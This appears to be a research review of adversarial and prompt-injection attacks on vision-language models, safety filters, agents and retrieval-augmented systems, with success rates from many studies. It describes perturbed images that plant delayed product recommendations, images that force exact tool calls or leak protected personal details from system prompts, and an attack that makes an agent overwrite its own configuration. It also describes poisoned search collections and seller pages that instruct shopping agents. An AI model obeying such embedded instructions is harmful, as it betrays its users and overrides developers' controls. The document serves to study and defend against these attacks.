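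Zhang and colleagues find that the altered pictures often work as well as written instructions, or better. But these models were poor at following instructions. LLaVA answered in Spanish 1% of the time when the user asked for it in writing, and 21% of the time when given an altered picture. The researchers suggest that LLaVA's later training on image questions suppressed abilities its language model still had, and that the picture brought them back. A current model would follow the written request almost every time, so the comparison would look quite different today.

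ChatGPT judged about 96% of the answers to altered pictures relevant to both the question and the picture. No users took part, and relevance alone does not show that the answers would convince them. Zhang and colleagues list the persuasiveness of such answers as a question for future research.

The budget was also large, at 32/255, which lets a colour value move by up to an eighth of its full range. When the researchers halved it, the share of positive answers from MiniGPT-4 fell from 44% to 26%. At these settings, an attacker has to choose between a strong slant and a clean-looking picture.

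### A recommendation that waits

In February 2026, Schlarmann and Hein introduced Visual Memory Injection, an attack designed for long conversations. Their 2023 method is awkward for a real attacker because the altered picture either produces the target sentence whatever the user asks, or needs the user to ask one particular question straight after uploading it.

The first part of the method is benign anchoring. The search scores both a correct, harmless answer to an opening question, such as the name of the landmark in the photo, and the attacker's recommendation, given when the user later raises a chosen topic. If a pixel change makes the model give the recommendation at the start, the score for the harmless answer drops, so the search moves away from such changes.

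The second part, context-cycling, accounts for the attacker not knowing how long the user will chat before raising the topic. The search begins with a conversation containing only the opening question and its answer. It then adds unrelated question-and-answer pairs one at a time until the conversation has eight turns, and starts again with the short version. A picture that works only after one particular conversation scores badly on the others.

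The tests used a budget of 8/255 and three open models, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, whose names give sizes of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the four targets used 20 photos of striking but not very famous landmarks and promoted GameStop shares or a "National Freedom Party". The other two used 20 COCO photos and promoted a Motorola phone or a nonexistent "Apple iCar".

In the longest conversations, which had 27 turns, the user asked about the photo, asked 25 unrelated questions and then asked for the recommendation. More than 10,000 tokens could separate the photo from the final question. The model wrote a new reply at every turn, so the attacker could not rely on a prepared script. Two of the three sets of unrelated questions were not used in the search. In one of them, the user was planning a holiday and each question built on the last.

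Schlarmann and Hein checked the replies for keywords. They counted an attack as failed if the target was mentioned before the final answer, or if the final answer also named a competitor, such as Nvidia alongside GameStop. Four people then reviewed a sample of 56 replies from conversations counted as successes. They agreed with the keyword check every time and found 95.2% of the replies to the unrelated questions helpful. The sample included no conversations counted as failures, so it can't show whether the keyword check missed any successful attacks.

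The attack worked on at least some photos for every combination of model and target, including after long conversations. Schlarmann and Hein plot the success rates as curves and describe them as substantial. Each curve rests on only 20 photos, so a single photo moves the rate by five percentage points. If the attack works on 10 of the 20, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 27% and 73%. Small gaps between curves may therefore be due to chance, though large ones are informative. The researchers report that Qwen3-VL generally resisted the attack better than the older Qwen2.5-VL.

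The new method performed much better than the 2023 method. On Qwen3-VL with the GameStop target, the 2023 method failed almost completely after the first turn. The model sometimes still recommended the stock when asked, but it also mentioned the stock in replies to unrelated questions, which would alert the user. Benign anchoring fixed much of this leakage, but it helped only in very short conversations unless the search also used a longer history. A fixed history of eight turns extended the effect, and cycling through different history lengths gave the best results, especially late in the conversation.

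Users will rarely use the attacker's exact wording. Schlarmann and Hein reworded both the opening question and the final one in three ways, for instance by asking for a good stock to bet on, and the success rate dropped only slightly. They also tested pictures built on Qwen3-VL on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. With the GameStop target, the success rates were similar to those on the original model.

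In the published conversations, LLaVA-OneVision told the user that it had bought some GameStop shares for itself earlier that day. Qwen3-VL recommended buying immediately, then warned that the stock was volatile and suggested talking to a financial adviser. Both replies count as successful attacks, although the second user was at least told to check. Earlier replies were sometimes odd too. After identifying a building in Seville, Qwen2.5-VL recommended Seville again when the user asked about affordable holidays in Europe. The keyword check ignores this kind of oddity, and a user might also overlook it.

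The attack works only if the user raises the chosen topic in the same conversation as the photo. People who start a new chat for each subject would never trigger it, and neither would people using a product that removes old pictures from the model's input. The experiments used one picture per conversation, at a resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, far below that of an ordinary phone photo.

### Photos that set off the safety filter

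Many services run a separate guard model that checks each request before the assistant sees it. Researchers have mostly studied how to get forbidden content past such filters. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (August 2026), Shi, Yin and colleagues instead made the filter reject honest requests. For example, a user finds a harmless photo online, asks the assistant to remove the background, and is told that the request violates the rules.

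Shi and colleagues wanted the attack to work on requests they could not foresee, so they collected violent and sexual pictures and altered the harmless photo so that the encoder's numerical representation of it moved closer to those of the whole collection. Matching a single forbidden picture worked less well, probably because the search copied details of that picture instead of what the forbidden pictures had in common. They also altered the photo to push the filter towards the verdict "unsafe" on some sample requests.

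The experiments covered four open guard models and photos from two standard collections. For each photo, a language model wrote ten realistic requests, including edits, stories and questions about details. The guard models rejected almost none of these requests with the original photos. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, they rejected between 70.4% and 80.6%, depending on the guard model and the collection. At 16/255, the range was 75.6% to 85.9%.

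The attacks again succeeded less often on requests the attacker had not seen. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's filter, at 8/255, an earlier method that optimises only for sample requests succeeded 95.2% of the time on those samples but 64.3% of the time on realistic new ones. The new method's success rate fell from 98.4% to 78.4%. Testing only on the attacker's own prompts would have hidden most of the difference between the two methods.

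The attacker can also choose which violation the filter reports. By collecting only pictures of one kind, Shi and colleagues made Meta's filter label harmless photos as violent crime in 80.6% of cases and as sex-related crime in 79.8%. If a service counts violations against the account, an honest customer could lose access over a harmless photo. The attack also gives users a reason to distrust the filter, or to switch it off where they can.

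The attack usually still worked on compressed or smoothed pictures. Ordinary JPEG compression reduced the success rate on Meta's filter from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing reduced it to 61.4%. This matters because many of the other experiments fed the computed pixels straight into the model. Shi and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but they base this on example pictures and a computed similarity score rather than on tests with viewers.

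### Attacks on models other than the one under test

Pictures built for one of the four filters triggered the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the different image encoders. An attacker would therefore need to know which filter a service runs and have its weights. They point out that this specificity is an advantage for a rival company, because the pictures would disrupt the competitor's service without affecting its own.

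Images made to slant a model's answers transferred to other models better than image hijacks made to produce an exact text, and the looser goal probably helps. Zhang and colleagues made images using MiniGPT-4 and tested them on LLaVA, where the share of positive answers rose from 13% to 47%. They kept ten versions of each perturbation and reported only the best one, which makes the result look stronger, but an attacker who can test on the victim's model could do the same.

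The tests on the two descendants of Qwen3-VL suggest that shared ancestry helps attackers even more. If a company trains an open model further and keeps its own version secret, attackers can still use the public original to develop attacks, provided the two are close enough. Bailey and colleagues defend white-box research on the related ground that developers build many products on open models.

They also argue that flaws in open models suggest similar flaws in closed ones. That is a reasonable warning, but it does not give an attacker a way to find the right pixels. Schlarmann and Hein describe attacking models available only through an interface as an open challenge for their method. When Zhang and colleagues tried their MiniGPT-4 pictures on GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, 23% of the answers were positive, compared with 28% for the unaltered photos.

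## Experiments on commercial models reached only through their interfaces

Chen and colleagues tried two transfer attacks on GPT-5.5, a commercial OpenAI model, and each failed in all 200 of its trials. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a 69.6% success rate for its own transfer attack on the same model. Both groups computed their pictures on open models, without access to OpenAI's weights. But Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it produced an exact harmful output, whereas Jia and colleagues checked whether the model's description of one picture resembled a different picture.

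### Exact outputs under a real task

Chen and colleagues set four requirements for a realistic test:

- The user asks a specific question about the picture, so the attack has to compete with a real task.
- The attacker changes only the picture, and not the user's prompt, the developer's instructions or the chat history.
- The attack achieves a concrete harmful goal that the attacker chose. A vague answer or a change of tone is not enough.
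- The attack works on leading models through their public interfaces, without weights or other internal data.

Their test used 100 scanned documents, each with a question about its contents. In the main scenario, the model also had access to a tool, such as one that pays a bill, and the developer instructed it to use the tool only if the user's request required it. The attacker tried to make the model call that tool with particular arguments. An attempt succeeded only if the model actually made the call, rather than just announcing it, in the correct format and with exactly those arguments.

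The table gives the success rates for this goal on three commercial models.

| Attack | Change to the picture | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARE | Computed perturbation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TransferEns | Computed perturbation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CoTTA | Faint text and a perturbation | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| LangVPI | Written instruction | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| Repeat-After-Me | Written text, refined by repeated tests | 47% | 47% | 85% |

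ARE, an earlier attack on web agents, computes its perturbation on four versions of the CLIP encoder, which accept only small images. Chen and colleagues suspected that the low resolution might be the problem, so they built TransferEns, which uses three complete open vision-language models, works at higher resolutions and puts no limit on the pixel changes. It still failed every time, on both the open and the commercial models tested. Zero successes in 100 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and a better method might succeed more often. But a larger perturbation budget would not have helped, because the pixel changes were already unlimited.

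Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduce CoTTA in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*. The attack aims to make commercial models output a chosen sentence while keeping the visual change hard to see, and they report much better results than earlier attacks. However, they use a looser definition of success, which includes answers that contain or imply the attacker's message in other words. Under the stricter test, CoTTA's success rate never exceeded 10%.

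In a second scenario, the developer's instructions contained invented personal details, such as health conditions, and told the model not to reveal them. The four older attacks extracted the chosen detail from the commercial models in at most 1% of trials. Repeat-After-Me, Chen and colleagues' attack, extracted it in 90% of trials on Claude Opus 4.7 and in 99% on each of the other two commercial models. On three open models, it succeeded in at least 82% of trials in both scenarios.

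The two scenarios involve different harms. An unwanted tool call can hurt the user directly, for instance by paying the wrong person. A health condition revealed in a private chat is initially visible only to the user, and does harm only if the attacker can read the answer, as in a shared channel. The tool-call results are also relevant to redirection, because a web address must be exact, as a tool call must, but Chen and colleagues did not test web addresses.

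### Pictures that a model takes for other pictures

In most papers that report high transfer rates, the attacker has an easier goal. The attacker picks a source photo, such as a street, and an unrelated target photo, such as a kite, then alters the street photo until open encoders produce similar numbers for both. The white-box attack that made Qwen3-VL identify a dog as a cat worked the same way. If a commercial model's encoder represents pictures in a similar way to the open encoders, the model will describe the altered street photo as something like a kite.

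Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested such an attack on 1,000 pairs of photos with changes of up to 16/255. They had each commercial model describe the altered photo and the target photo. They then had GPT-4o rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, with instructions to focus on the main subject and ignore fine details. A score between 0.5 and 0.7 means that the subject is the same but details are missing or the perspective differs, while 0.3 to 0.5 means only that the descriptions are related.

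Yuan and colleagues used 0.5 as their main threshold for success, but they also published the results for three others.

| Model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |

The success rate of the same attack on Claude Opus 4.6 can be 94% or 12%, depending on the threshold, which matters when comparing papers. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports rates of up to 97% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and up to 93% when the attack is built without querying the commercial model. However, it counts any similarity of 0.3 or more as a success.

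The strictest column probably understates the attack's success, because two accurate descriptions of the same photo can mention different details and might well score below 0.9. Counting keywords partly avoids this problem. GPT-4o extracted up to three nouns from the description of each target photo, and Yuan and colleagues checked whether those nouns appeared in the description of the altered photo. At least one noun appeared for 92% of pictures on Claude Opus 4.6 and 73% on GPT-5.4, but all of them appeared for only 28% and 20%, respectively.

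Yuan and colleagues ran four older attacks through the same procedure on 100 pairs. On the commercial models, these attacks scored at most 1% at the 0.5 threshold and at most 9% at 0.3. If the judge were inclined to find any two descriptions similar, the older attacks would have scored well too. A lenient judge therefore does not explain the newer attacks' results, and the newer perturbations do make commercial models describe something that is not in the picture.

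#### How much the definition explains

The results are compatible because it is much easier to make a model produce an approximate subject, such as a loosely worded stock tip, than an exact string. Ding and colleagues make a similar point about earlier attacks, which match a picture to another natural picture and so give the attacker little control over the wording. An encoder can associate an ordinary photo with the word "kite", but not with a particular tool call.

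The experiments also differ in their pictures and questions. Yuan and colleagues used natural photos and asked only for a description, whereas Chen and colleagues used documents and asked a specific question about each. Yuan and colleagues say that their method is not designed for text-heavy pictures such as screenshots, and that they have not yet tested it with other kinds of questions. None of these studies scored the same altered pictures by both measures, so they do not show how much of the gap comes from the definition alone.

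*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a success rate of 76.5% on Claude 4.7, while Chen and colleagues report 0% for both of their transfer attacks on Claude Opus 4.7. The 76.5% is not the chance of hijacking an agent, and the 0% does not mean that Claude sees altered photos correctly.

A wrong description can still mislead people who can't check it against the picture, such as blind users. The attacker chooses the false subject, which makes the error worse than an ordinary mistake. But the attacker has little control over details, so the attack would be a poor way to change the total on a receipt or insert a link.

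#### What the attacker needs

Attacks on commercial models require larger changes than attacks on open models whose weights the attacker has. In a smaller test by Yuan and colleagues, the average success rate on three commercial models was 4% with changes of up to 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255 and 60% at 16/255. It reached 80% at 32/255, which the researchers consider far too large for viewers to overlook. In the previous section's experiments, changes of 4/255 were often enough to make an open model produce an exact sentence.

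The attacker also needs several different encoders. When Yuan and colleagues used one instead of three, the success rate was 6% on GPT-5.4, 14% on Gemini 3 Flash and 23% on Claude Opus 4.6. A perturbation computed on a single encoder tends to exploit that encoder's peculiarities. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) similarly argues that earlier methods transfer poorly because they use only the encoder's final layer and therefore overfit.

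Letting the model reason before it answered made little difference. The attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 was 46.1% with reasoning and 44.5% without, and on Claude Opus 4.6 it was 74.0% with reasoning and 76.8% without. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack takes effect when the model first processes the picture, so the later reasoning starts from false evidence.

#### Newer models

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested their attack on five more recent commercial models. They used 1,000 pairs of photos, changes of up to 16/255 and a similarity threshold of 0.5. The success rate was 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. It was 55.7% and 59.6% on two other versions of GPT-5.6.

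OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attack somewhat better than GPT-5.5. The success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack fell from 69.6% to 61.4%. The strongest earlier attack in their comparison, from *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), fell from 45.3% to 31.5%. Both attacks did slightly better on Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The attacks are also improving quickly. Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded more often on GPT-5.6 Sol than the earlier one did on GPT-5.5.

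These figures come from a single prompt, which asked for a description of at most 25 words. A description that short has room for little beyond the main subject, which is also what the judge checks for. Jia and colleagues chose their settings using tests on 100 pairs. The attack averaged 85.5% on six commercial models in those tests, but 75% on the full 1,000 pairs. The larger test is more reliable, and other small studies of this kind may also report figures that are too high.

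OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released still newer models, which none of these experiments cover.

### Written instructions

Repeat-After-Me, the only attack that often achieved an exact output in Chen and colleagues' test, writes text into the picture and computes no perturbation. This approach is older. In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues showed that CLIP would classify an apple as an iPod if the apple carried a paper label with that word, even though the label contained no instruction.

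Vision-language models can obey text in an image as well as be confused by it. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested this with a photo of a tiger that had an instruction written on it. Every model could read the text when the user asked what it said, but only the larger models, including LLaVA-72B and GPT-4o, correctly followed the instruction when the user asked what the picture showed. At that stage, greater capability made models more vulnerable, because the attack only worked on models that were good at following instructions.

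Early success rates look high partly because the user's request did little to compete with the injected instructions. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 12 kinds of instruction in everyday photos and made GPT-4-turbo obey up to 64% of the time while keeping the text inconspicuous. Chen and colleagues object that the model had no other task from the user. GPT-4-turbo has also long been superseded. In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), the user's prompt told the model to follow the instructions in the picture, and the researchers switched off the provider's guardrails for the commercial models. This setup is reasonable for studying how font size affects a jailbreak, but an honest user would not give the model such a prompt.

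Plain written instructions did much worse once the user asked a real question. LangVPI, which describes the attacker's task in ordinary language, produced the exact tool call at most 18% of the time on the commercial models and never extracted the personal details from them. It did better on some open models, extracting the personal details 53% of the time on Qwen3-VL-32B.

#### What the adaptive search adds

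Chen and colleagues changed the written text to specify the output the attacker wants instead of arguing for a different task. The model can then produce that output and still answer the user's question, so the two requests conflict less. Without further refinement, this raised the average success rate for tool calls on six models from 8.7% to 31.7%. Most of that gain came from the open models and Gemini. The rate rose from 0% to 4% on Claude Opus 4.7 and fell from 9% to 6% on GPT-5.5.

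A second language model then adapts the text to the model under attack, testing new versions on it and using the replies to improve the next round. The search could make up to 1,600 attempts per document. Text reused from earlier successes worked 6% of the time on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the search raised this to 47%. The attack needed less searching on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where reused text already worked 75% of the time.

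The 47% figure is therefore the share of documents for which the search found a picture that worked, not the chance that a random malicious picture will succeed. Successful searches took a median of 17 rounds on Claude Opus 4.7 and 12 on GPT-5.5, with 32 attempts per round. An attacker would typically have to send the service several hundred similar pictures for each success, which costs money and gives the provider a chance to notice.

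The search also used the user's actual question, which a content provider would have to guess. When Chen and colleagues moved the finished text to a different document with a different question, the success rate fell from 47% to 30% on GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another test, they kept the documents and questions but changed the model. Text refined on Claude Opus 4.7 worked in 20% of trials on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who knows neither the question nor the model would probably do worse than either test suggests, but written text still transfers better than computed pixels when the goal is an exact output.

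One explanation is that written text does not depend on the details of an encoder, because any model that reads well, whether from OpenAI or Google, will get much the same words from it. A perturbation, however, has to produce the same effect in encoders that may process the same pixels quite differently.

As Chen and colleagues faded the added line into the page, the success rate on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 dropped from 47% to zero. Very small text reduced it to 7% and 5%, respectively. Successful attacks on these two models would therefore probably be visible to a person who looked at the document. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, even text that nearly matched the page worked 77% of the time, so a reader might see nothing unusual. Visibility also matters less when an agent reads hundreds of documents that its user never opens.

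In all these tests, the picture was part of the user's own message, as when someone uploads a saved file. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to work less well when an agent fetches the picture through a tool, because developers train models to give content from tools less authority. They did not test this, although assistants that browse the web by themselves usually get pictures that way.

#### Text and pictures together

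Chen and colleagues also simulated OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, in a public chat channel. The attacker posts a message and a picture that the agent reads, which is more direct than placing an image on a web page, but the victim is still the agent's owner. The attacker tries to make the agent overwrite one of its own configuration files. The agent loads this file at every start, so a single success could affect later sessions.

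OpenClaw's instructions to the model include warnings about untrusted content. With these warnings in place, a written message alone never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after a long adaptive search. Adding a picture raised the rates to 90% and 100%, respectively. Chen and colleagues then repeated the attack successfully on a real OpenClaw agent. A developer who tests only text could therefore wrongly conclude that an agent is safe.

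### Signs and objects in real places

An attacker can put text in front of the camera instead of editing the picture. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, SceneTAP, that plans misleading text to match its surroundings in font, style and position. The text still worked after researchers printed it and photographed it again. Large printed letters easily survive a change of camera or lighting, unlike a faint perturbation.

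Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, studied where an attacker should place an object with text on it, such as a whiteboard or poster. The victim might be someone with smart glasses, or a robot that relies on a description of its surroundings. In one example, a whiteboard made a model describe a suburban street as a library.

The researchers first placed objects in virtual scenes of an office, a home and a suburb. One model chose the positions and a different model then described the scene. The attack succeeded in 57.5% to 66.5% of cases overall, depending on the models and the path of the camera. An attack counted as a success if the model obeyed the text or if its description shifted towards the attacker's claim. It counted as a failure if the model only reported the sign and its text. This distinction is sensible because a faithful description of a street should include its signs.

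For the real-world test, Li and Chen wrote text on physical objects and placed them in an office, a home and a suburb. The attack succeeded in 55.8% of cases on GPT-4o-mini and 52.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The test set contained 216 images, but many were copies of the same photos with changes such as blur or different brightness. If every photo had five copies, only 36 were original. The results are good evidence that the attack can work outside a simulation, but the percentages are less certain than they would be with 216 separate photos.

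Like the similarity scores for altered photos, these rates concern misleading descriptions. They do not show that a sign could force an exact tool call or web address. Misleading descriptions could still cause physical harm. Li and Chen give the example of an attacker who wants a model to describe a staircase as a flat area that is safe to walk on. A robot or a blind user might depend on that description.

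Twelve people rated how realistic the placed objects looked in the virtual scenes. The researchers' method averaged 4.63 out of 7, and a simpler method averaged 3.70. The ratings are some evidence of whether an object looks out of place, but the participants did not judge whether they would trust an assistant that repeated the object's message.

The models that described the scenes have all been superseded. The newest of them was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Li and Chen used only in the virtual scenes, where users asked only for a description of the scene. In the document tests, plain written instructions rarely or never worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It is an open question whether such models would also resist a sign in a real street, because a sign can legitimately be part of what the user wants to know.

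## Experiments with planted pages and poisoned search collections

When an assistant uses search, a planted page can affect its answer only if the search returns that page. Many experiments skip the search and give the page directly to the model. Their success rates measure how the model responds to a false page it has been given, but not how many users would be affected.

### From question to cited answer

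Suppose a user asks for the number of their bank's helpline. A typical assistant works in five steps:

1. It writes one or more search queries based on the question.
2. A search engine, or a search system run by the developer, looks for matching texts.
3. The system selects a few of them. It may first cut long pages into passages and use a second model to rank the passages again.
4. It puts the selected passages, or sometimes only the short snippets from the results page, in the language model's input next to the question.
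5. The model writes an answer and adds links to some of its sources.

Many retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems search with an encoder, which turns the question and every text in the collection into lists of numbers. The system then gives the language model the texts whose numbers are closest to the question's, often about five. This search finds texts on the same topic as the question but doesn't check whether they are true.

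Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions for a successful attack. The search must return the planted text, and the model must then adopt it, either by believing a false statement or by obeying an instruction. The chance of success is the product of the two:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted, once retrieved)

If a page with a false helpline number reaches the model in 10% of searches, and the model repeats the number in half of those, users get the false number in 5% of searches.

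### A few false texts among millions

Zou and colleagues used three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts each, taken from Wikipedia and other web pages. For each collection, they chose 100 factual questions and a wrong answer to each, then added five short false texts per question. Google's PaLM 2, which received five passages per question, gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. GPT-4 did so for 97%, 93% and 92%.

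These figures are slightly too high, because a reply counted as a success if it contained the wrong answer anywhere. In one such reply, GPT-4 wrote that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on the first collection fell from 97% to 92%.

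Simpler attacks showed that both conditions matter. Texts that only repeated the question always reached the model but produced the wrong answer at most 6% of the time. In the first collection, texts with only the false statement made up about half of the passages the model read and produced the wrong answer 69% of the time.

An attack with five texts among 2.7 million can succeed because the model reads only the passages the search returns. In the first collection, 96% of those passages were planted, so the main result describes an assistant that reads almost nothing except false texts. The size of the collection matters much less than this share. With 21 million passages from Wikipedia, the success rate was still between 94% and 100%. When the researchers had the model read 50 passages instead of five, the rate on one collection fell from 99% to 41%.

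Real search systems also process documents in ways the original test did not. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* that many published attacks weaken substantially when the system cuts documents into passages and ranks them a second time. Their own attack, designed for such systems, holds up better.

PaLM 2 and GPT-4 are long out of date. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested newer models in 15 scenarios and reports success in seven of them on GPT-5.3, nine on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 on Llama 4. The gap between GPT-5.3 and Claude could easily be due to chance, but Llama 4 is probably more vulnerable than GPT-5.3. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) allowed the attacker only one text of at most 100 words. Earlier attacks mostly avoided mentioning the correct answer, which might remind the model of what it already knows. The new attack names the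 correct answer and rejects it. It was the most effective of five attacks on one small model, but others did better on some of the seven other models. A test with a single attack can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

### Five false passages out of ten

Suppose the assistant reads ten passages about the bank. Five are planted and give the same false number. Of the five genuine passages, three give the right number, and these come from the bank, a consumer group and a newspaper. The other two discuss fees and give no number. The answer depends on how the assistant settles the conflict. The weights in this table are invented.

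| How the assistant decides | Score for the false number | Score for the right number |
|---|---|---|
| It counts passages | 5 | 3 |
| It counts publishers, and one site published all five false passages | 1 | 3 |
| It gives the bank 5 points, established publishers 2 each and unknown sites 0.5 each | 2.5 | 9 |
| It uses the same points, but the false pages pass for established publishers | 10 | 9 |

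Choosing the answer that appears in the most passages gives the wrong result here, even though only half of the passages are false. This happens because every planted passage answers the question, while genuine pages on the same topic often do not.

Real models follow neither rule exactly. Zou and colleagues varied the number of false passages among the five that PaLM 2 read. In the first collection, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one false passage, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. If only the share of false passages mattered, five out of ten would give a rate of about 80%, midway between the rates for two and three out of five. A strict majority vote would give 0% with one or two false passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) claims that PoisonedRAG works only when false texts outnumber those with the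 correct answer. The 48% success rate with one false passage may be compatible with this claim, because some of the four genuine passages may not have contained the answer.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, provide better evidence on newer systems by testing deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they prepared documents that argued for a false conclusion but contained no instructions, and added them to the material the agents could search. They counted an attack as successful only if the report endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

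Across six combinations of open agent software and language model, no report endorsed the false conclusion without the planted documents. With one planted document, 54.7% did. The rate was 61.0% with three documents and 58.3% with five, so adding more documents made little difference. The apparent source had a larger effect. With three documents, the rate was 61.0% when they named a prestigious institution and 46.2% when they named an obscure one. Documents written like research papers worked much better than social media posts, which had a rate of 37.5%.

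Google's Gemini Deep Research was more influenced by how prestigious a source looked. It endorsed the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the source looked prestigious, 46% when it looked middling and 8% when it looked obscure. The number of documents also affected it more, with the rate rising from 27% for one document to 54% for three. The researchers had to supply these documents through the product's interface for local files, and an assistant may well trust its user's files more than a stranger's web page.

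A language model had generated the prestigious institutions behind these sources, and their names appeared in documents that the researchers controlled. An attacker could do the same, as in the last row of the table. Weighing sources protects the user only if the assistant checks who published a page, rather than relying on the page's own description of its publisher.

### Orders and false statements

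Most of the planted pages in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), contained instructions for the assistant. The researchers published 50 pages for invented products and news sites on their own domain, and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot and the search assistant Perplexity for recommendations. Without an attack, Bing recommended both of two similar cameras every time. After the researchers added a hidden instruction to one camera's page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other.

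The attack could also offset the disadvantage of an unknown brand. When the invented cameras competed with real ones from companies such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% with one. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time.

In these tests, the prompt told the assistant to look on the researchers' site, so the results show little about retrieval. In a smaller test with an ordinary search, the researchers planted a claim in a footnote on their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked highly, and the claim influenced both assistants.

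Sellers have a strong incentive to copy each other's attacks. When four products competed, each seller gained by attacking, whether or not the others did, but all four products got fewer recommendations as attacks spread. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained attacks. Nestaas and colleagues compare the sellers' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

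In some cases, addressing the assistant and praising the product was enough, without an explicit order. A filter can look for signs of an order, such as text that is addressed to a machine or hidden from human visitors. The page with the false helpline number has neither, and may differ from an honest page only in a few digits, so catching the error requires knowing the right number or looking it up.

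*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) points out that several attacks present the falsehood as a correction or an update, which is also how honest publishers report new facts. It also tested a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter missed all of PoisonedRAG's false passages from the first collection, but only 6.2% of the false medical passages that the study generated from the same template. A filter that does well in one test may therefore be useless in another.

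Zhu and colleagues had five models with search access judge each document, and all five classified every document in the final set as misleading. The agents had therefore adopted conclusions that models could recognise as false when asked to check. Some of the checkers, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, also ran the agents. The unanimous result does not measure how good the models are at checking facts, because the researchers revised or removed any document that a model took for genuine.

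When the false documents arrived at the start of the research, 40.5% of reports endorsed the false claim, and when they arrived just before the agent wrote the report, 85.5% did. Agents that received the documents early probably found evidence in later searches that displaced the claim.

### Sellers who instruct the user's agent

A page can contain instructions but no false facts, like the seller's page in the study by Wang and colleagues. In their experiments, GPT-5 was the shopping agent and chose among three products. Six language models, including GPT-5, played the users. The researchers tested 144 cases per user model in each of three simulated environments.

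| Environment | Users who accepted the seller's product, without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Connecting the product to the user's needs increased acceptance the most. In PARE, with GPT-5 as the user, the acceptance rate was 11.8% without instructions to the agent. Instructions that only promoted the product raised it to 43.8%. Also telling the agent to connect the product to the user's needs raised it to 79.9%, and adding an offer of practical help raised it to 88.2%. With the offer of help but without the personal connection, the rate was only 34.0%.

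Length alone did not explain the effect. The researchers showed the simulated user several versions of each of 43 proposals. It accepted 55.8% of the ordinary versions, 60.5% of versions more than twice as long, and 90.7% of versions that correctly matched the product to the user's needs. It rejected every version whose configuration did not fit those needs.

The seller's product always met the user's basic requirements, so the experiments do not show that an agent could sell something plainly unsuitable. Users accepted the product less often when its rivals were better and cheaper. In a separate test with longer conversations, full approval of the provider's goal rose from two to six of 25 tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent received the seller's text in every case. A simulated user may also be easier to persuade than a person spending their own money.

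### Collections that contain pictures

Some assistants also search photos, charts and scanned pages. Their encoders turn pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, so a written question can bring up a picture. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) attacks such collections by adding false pairs of pictures and text. One method it compares perturbs a picture until its numbers are close to those of the picture in a user's question.

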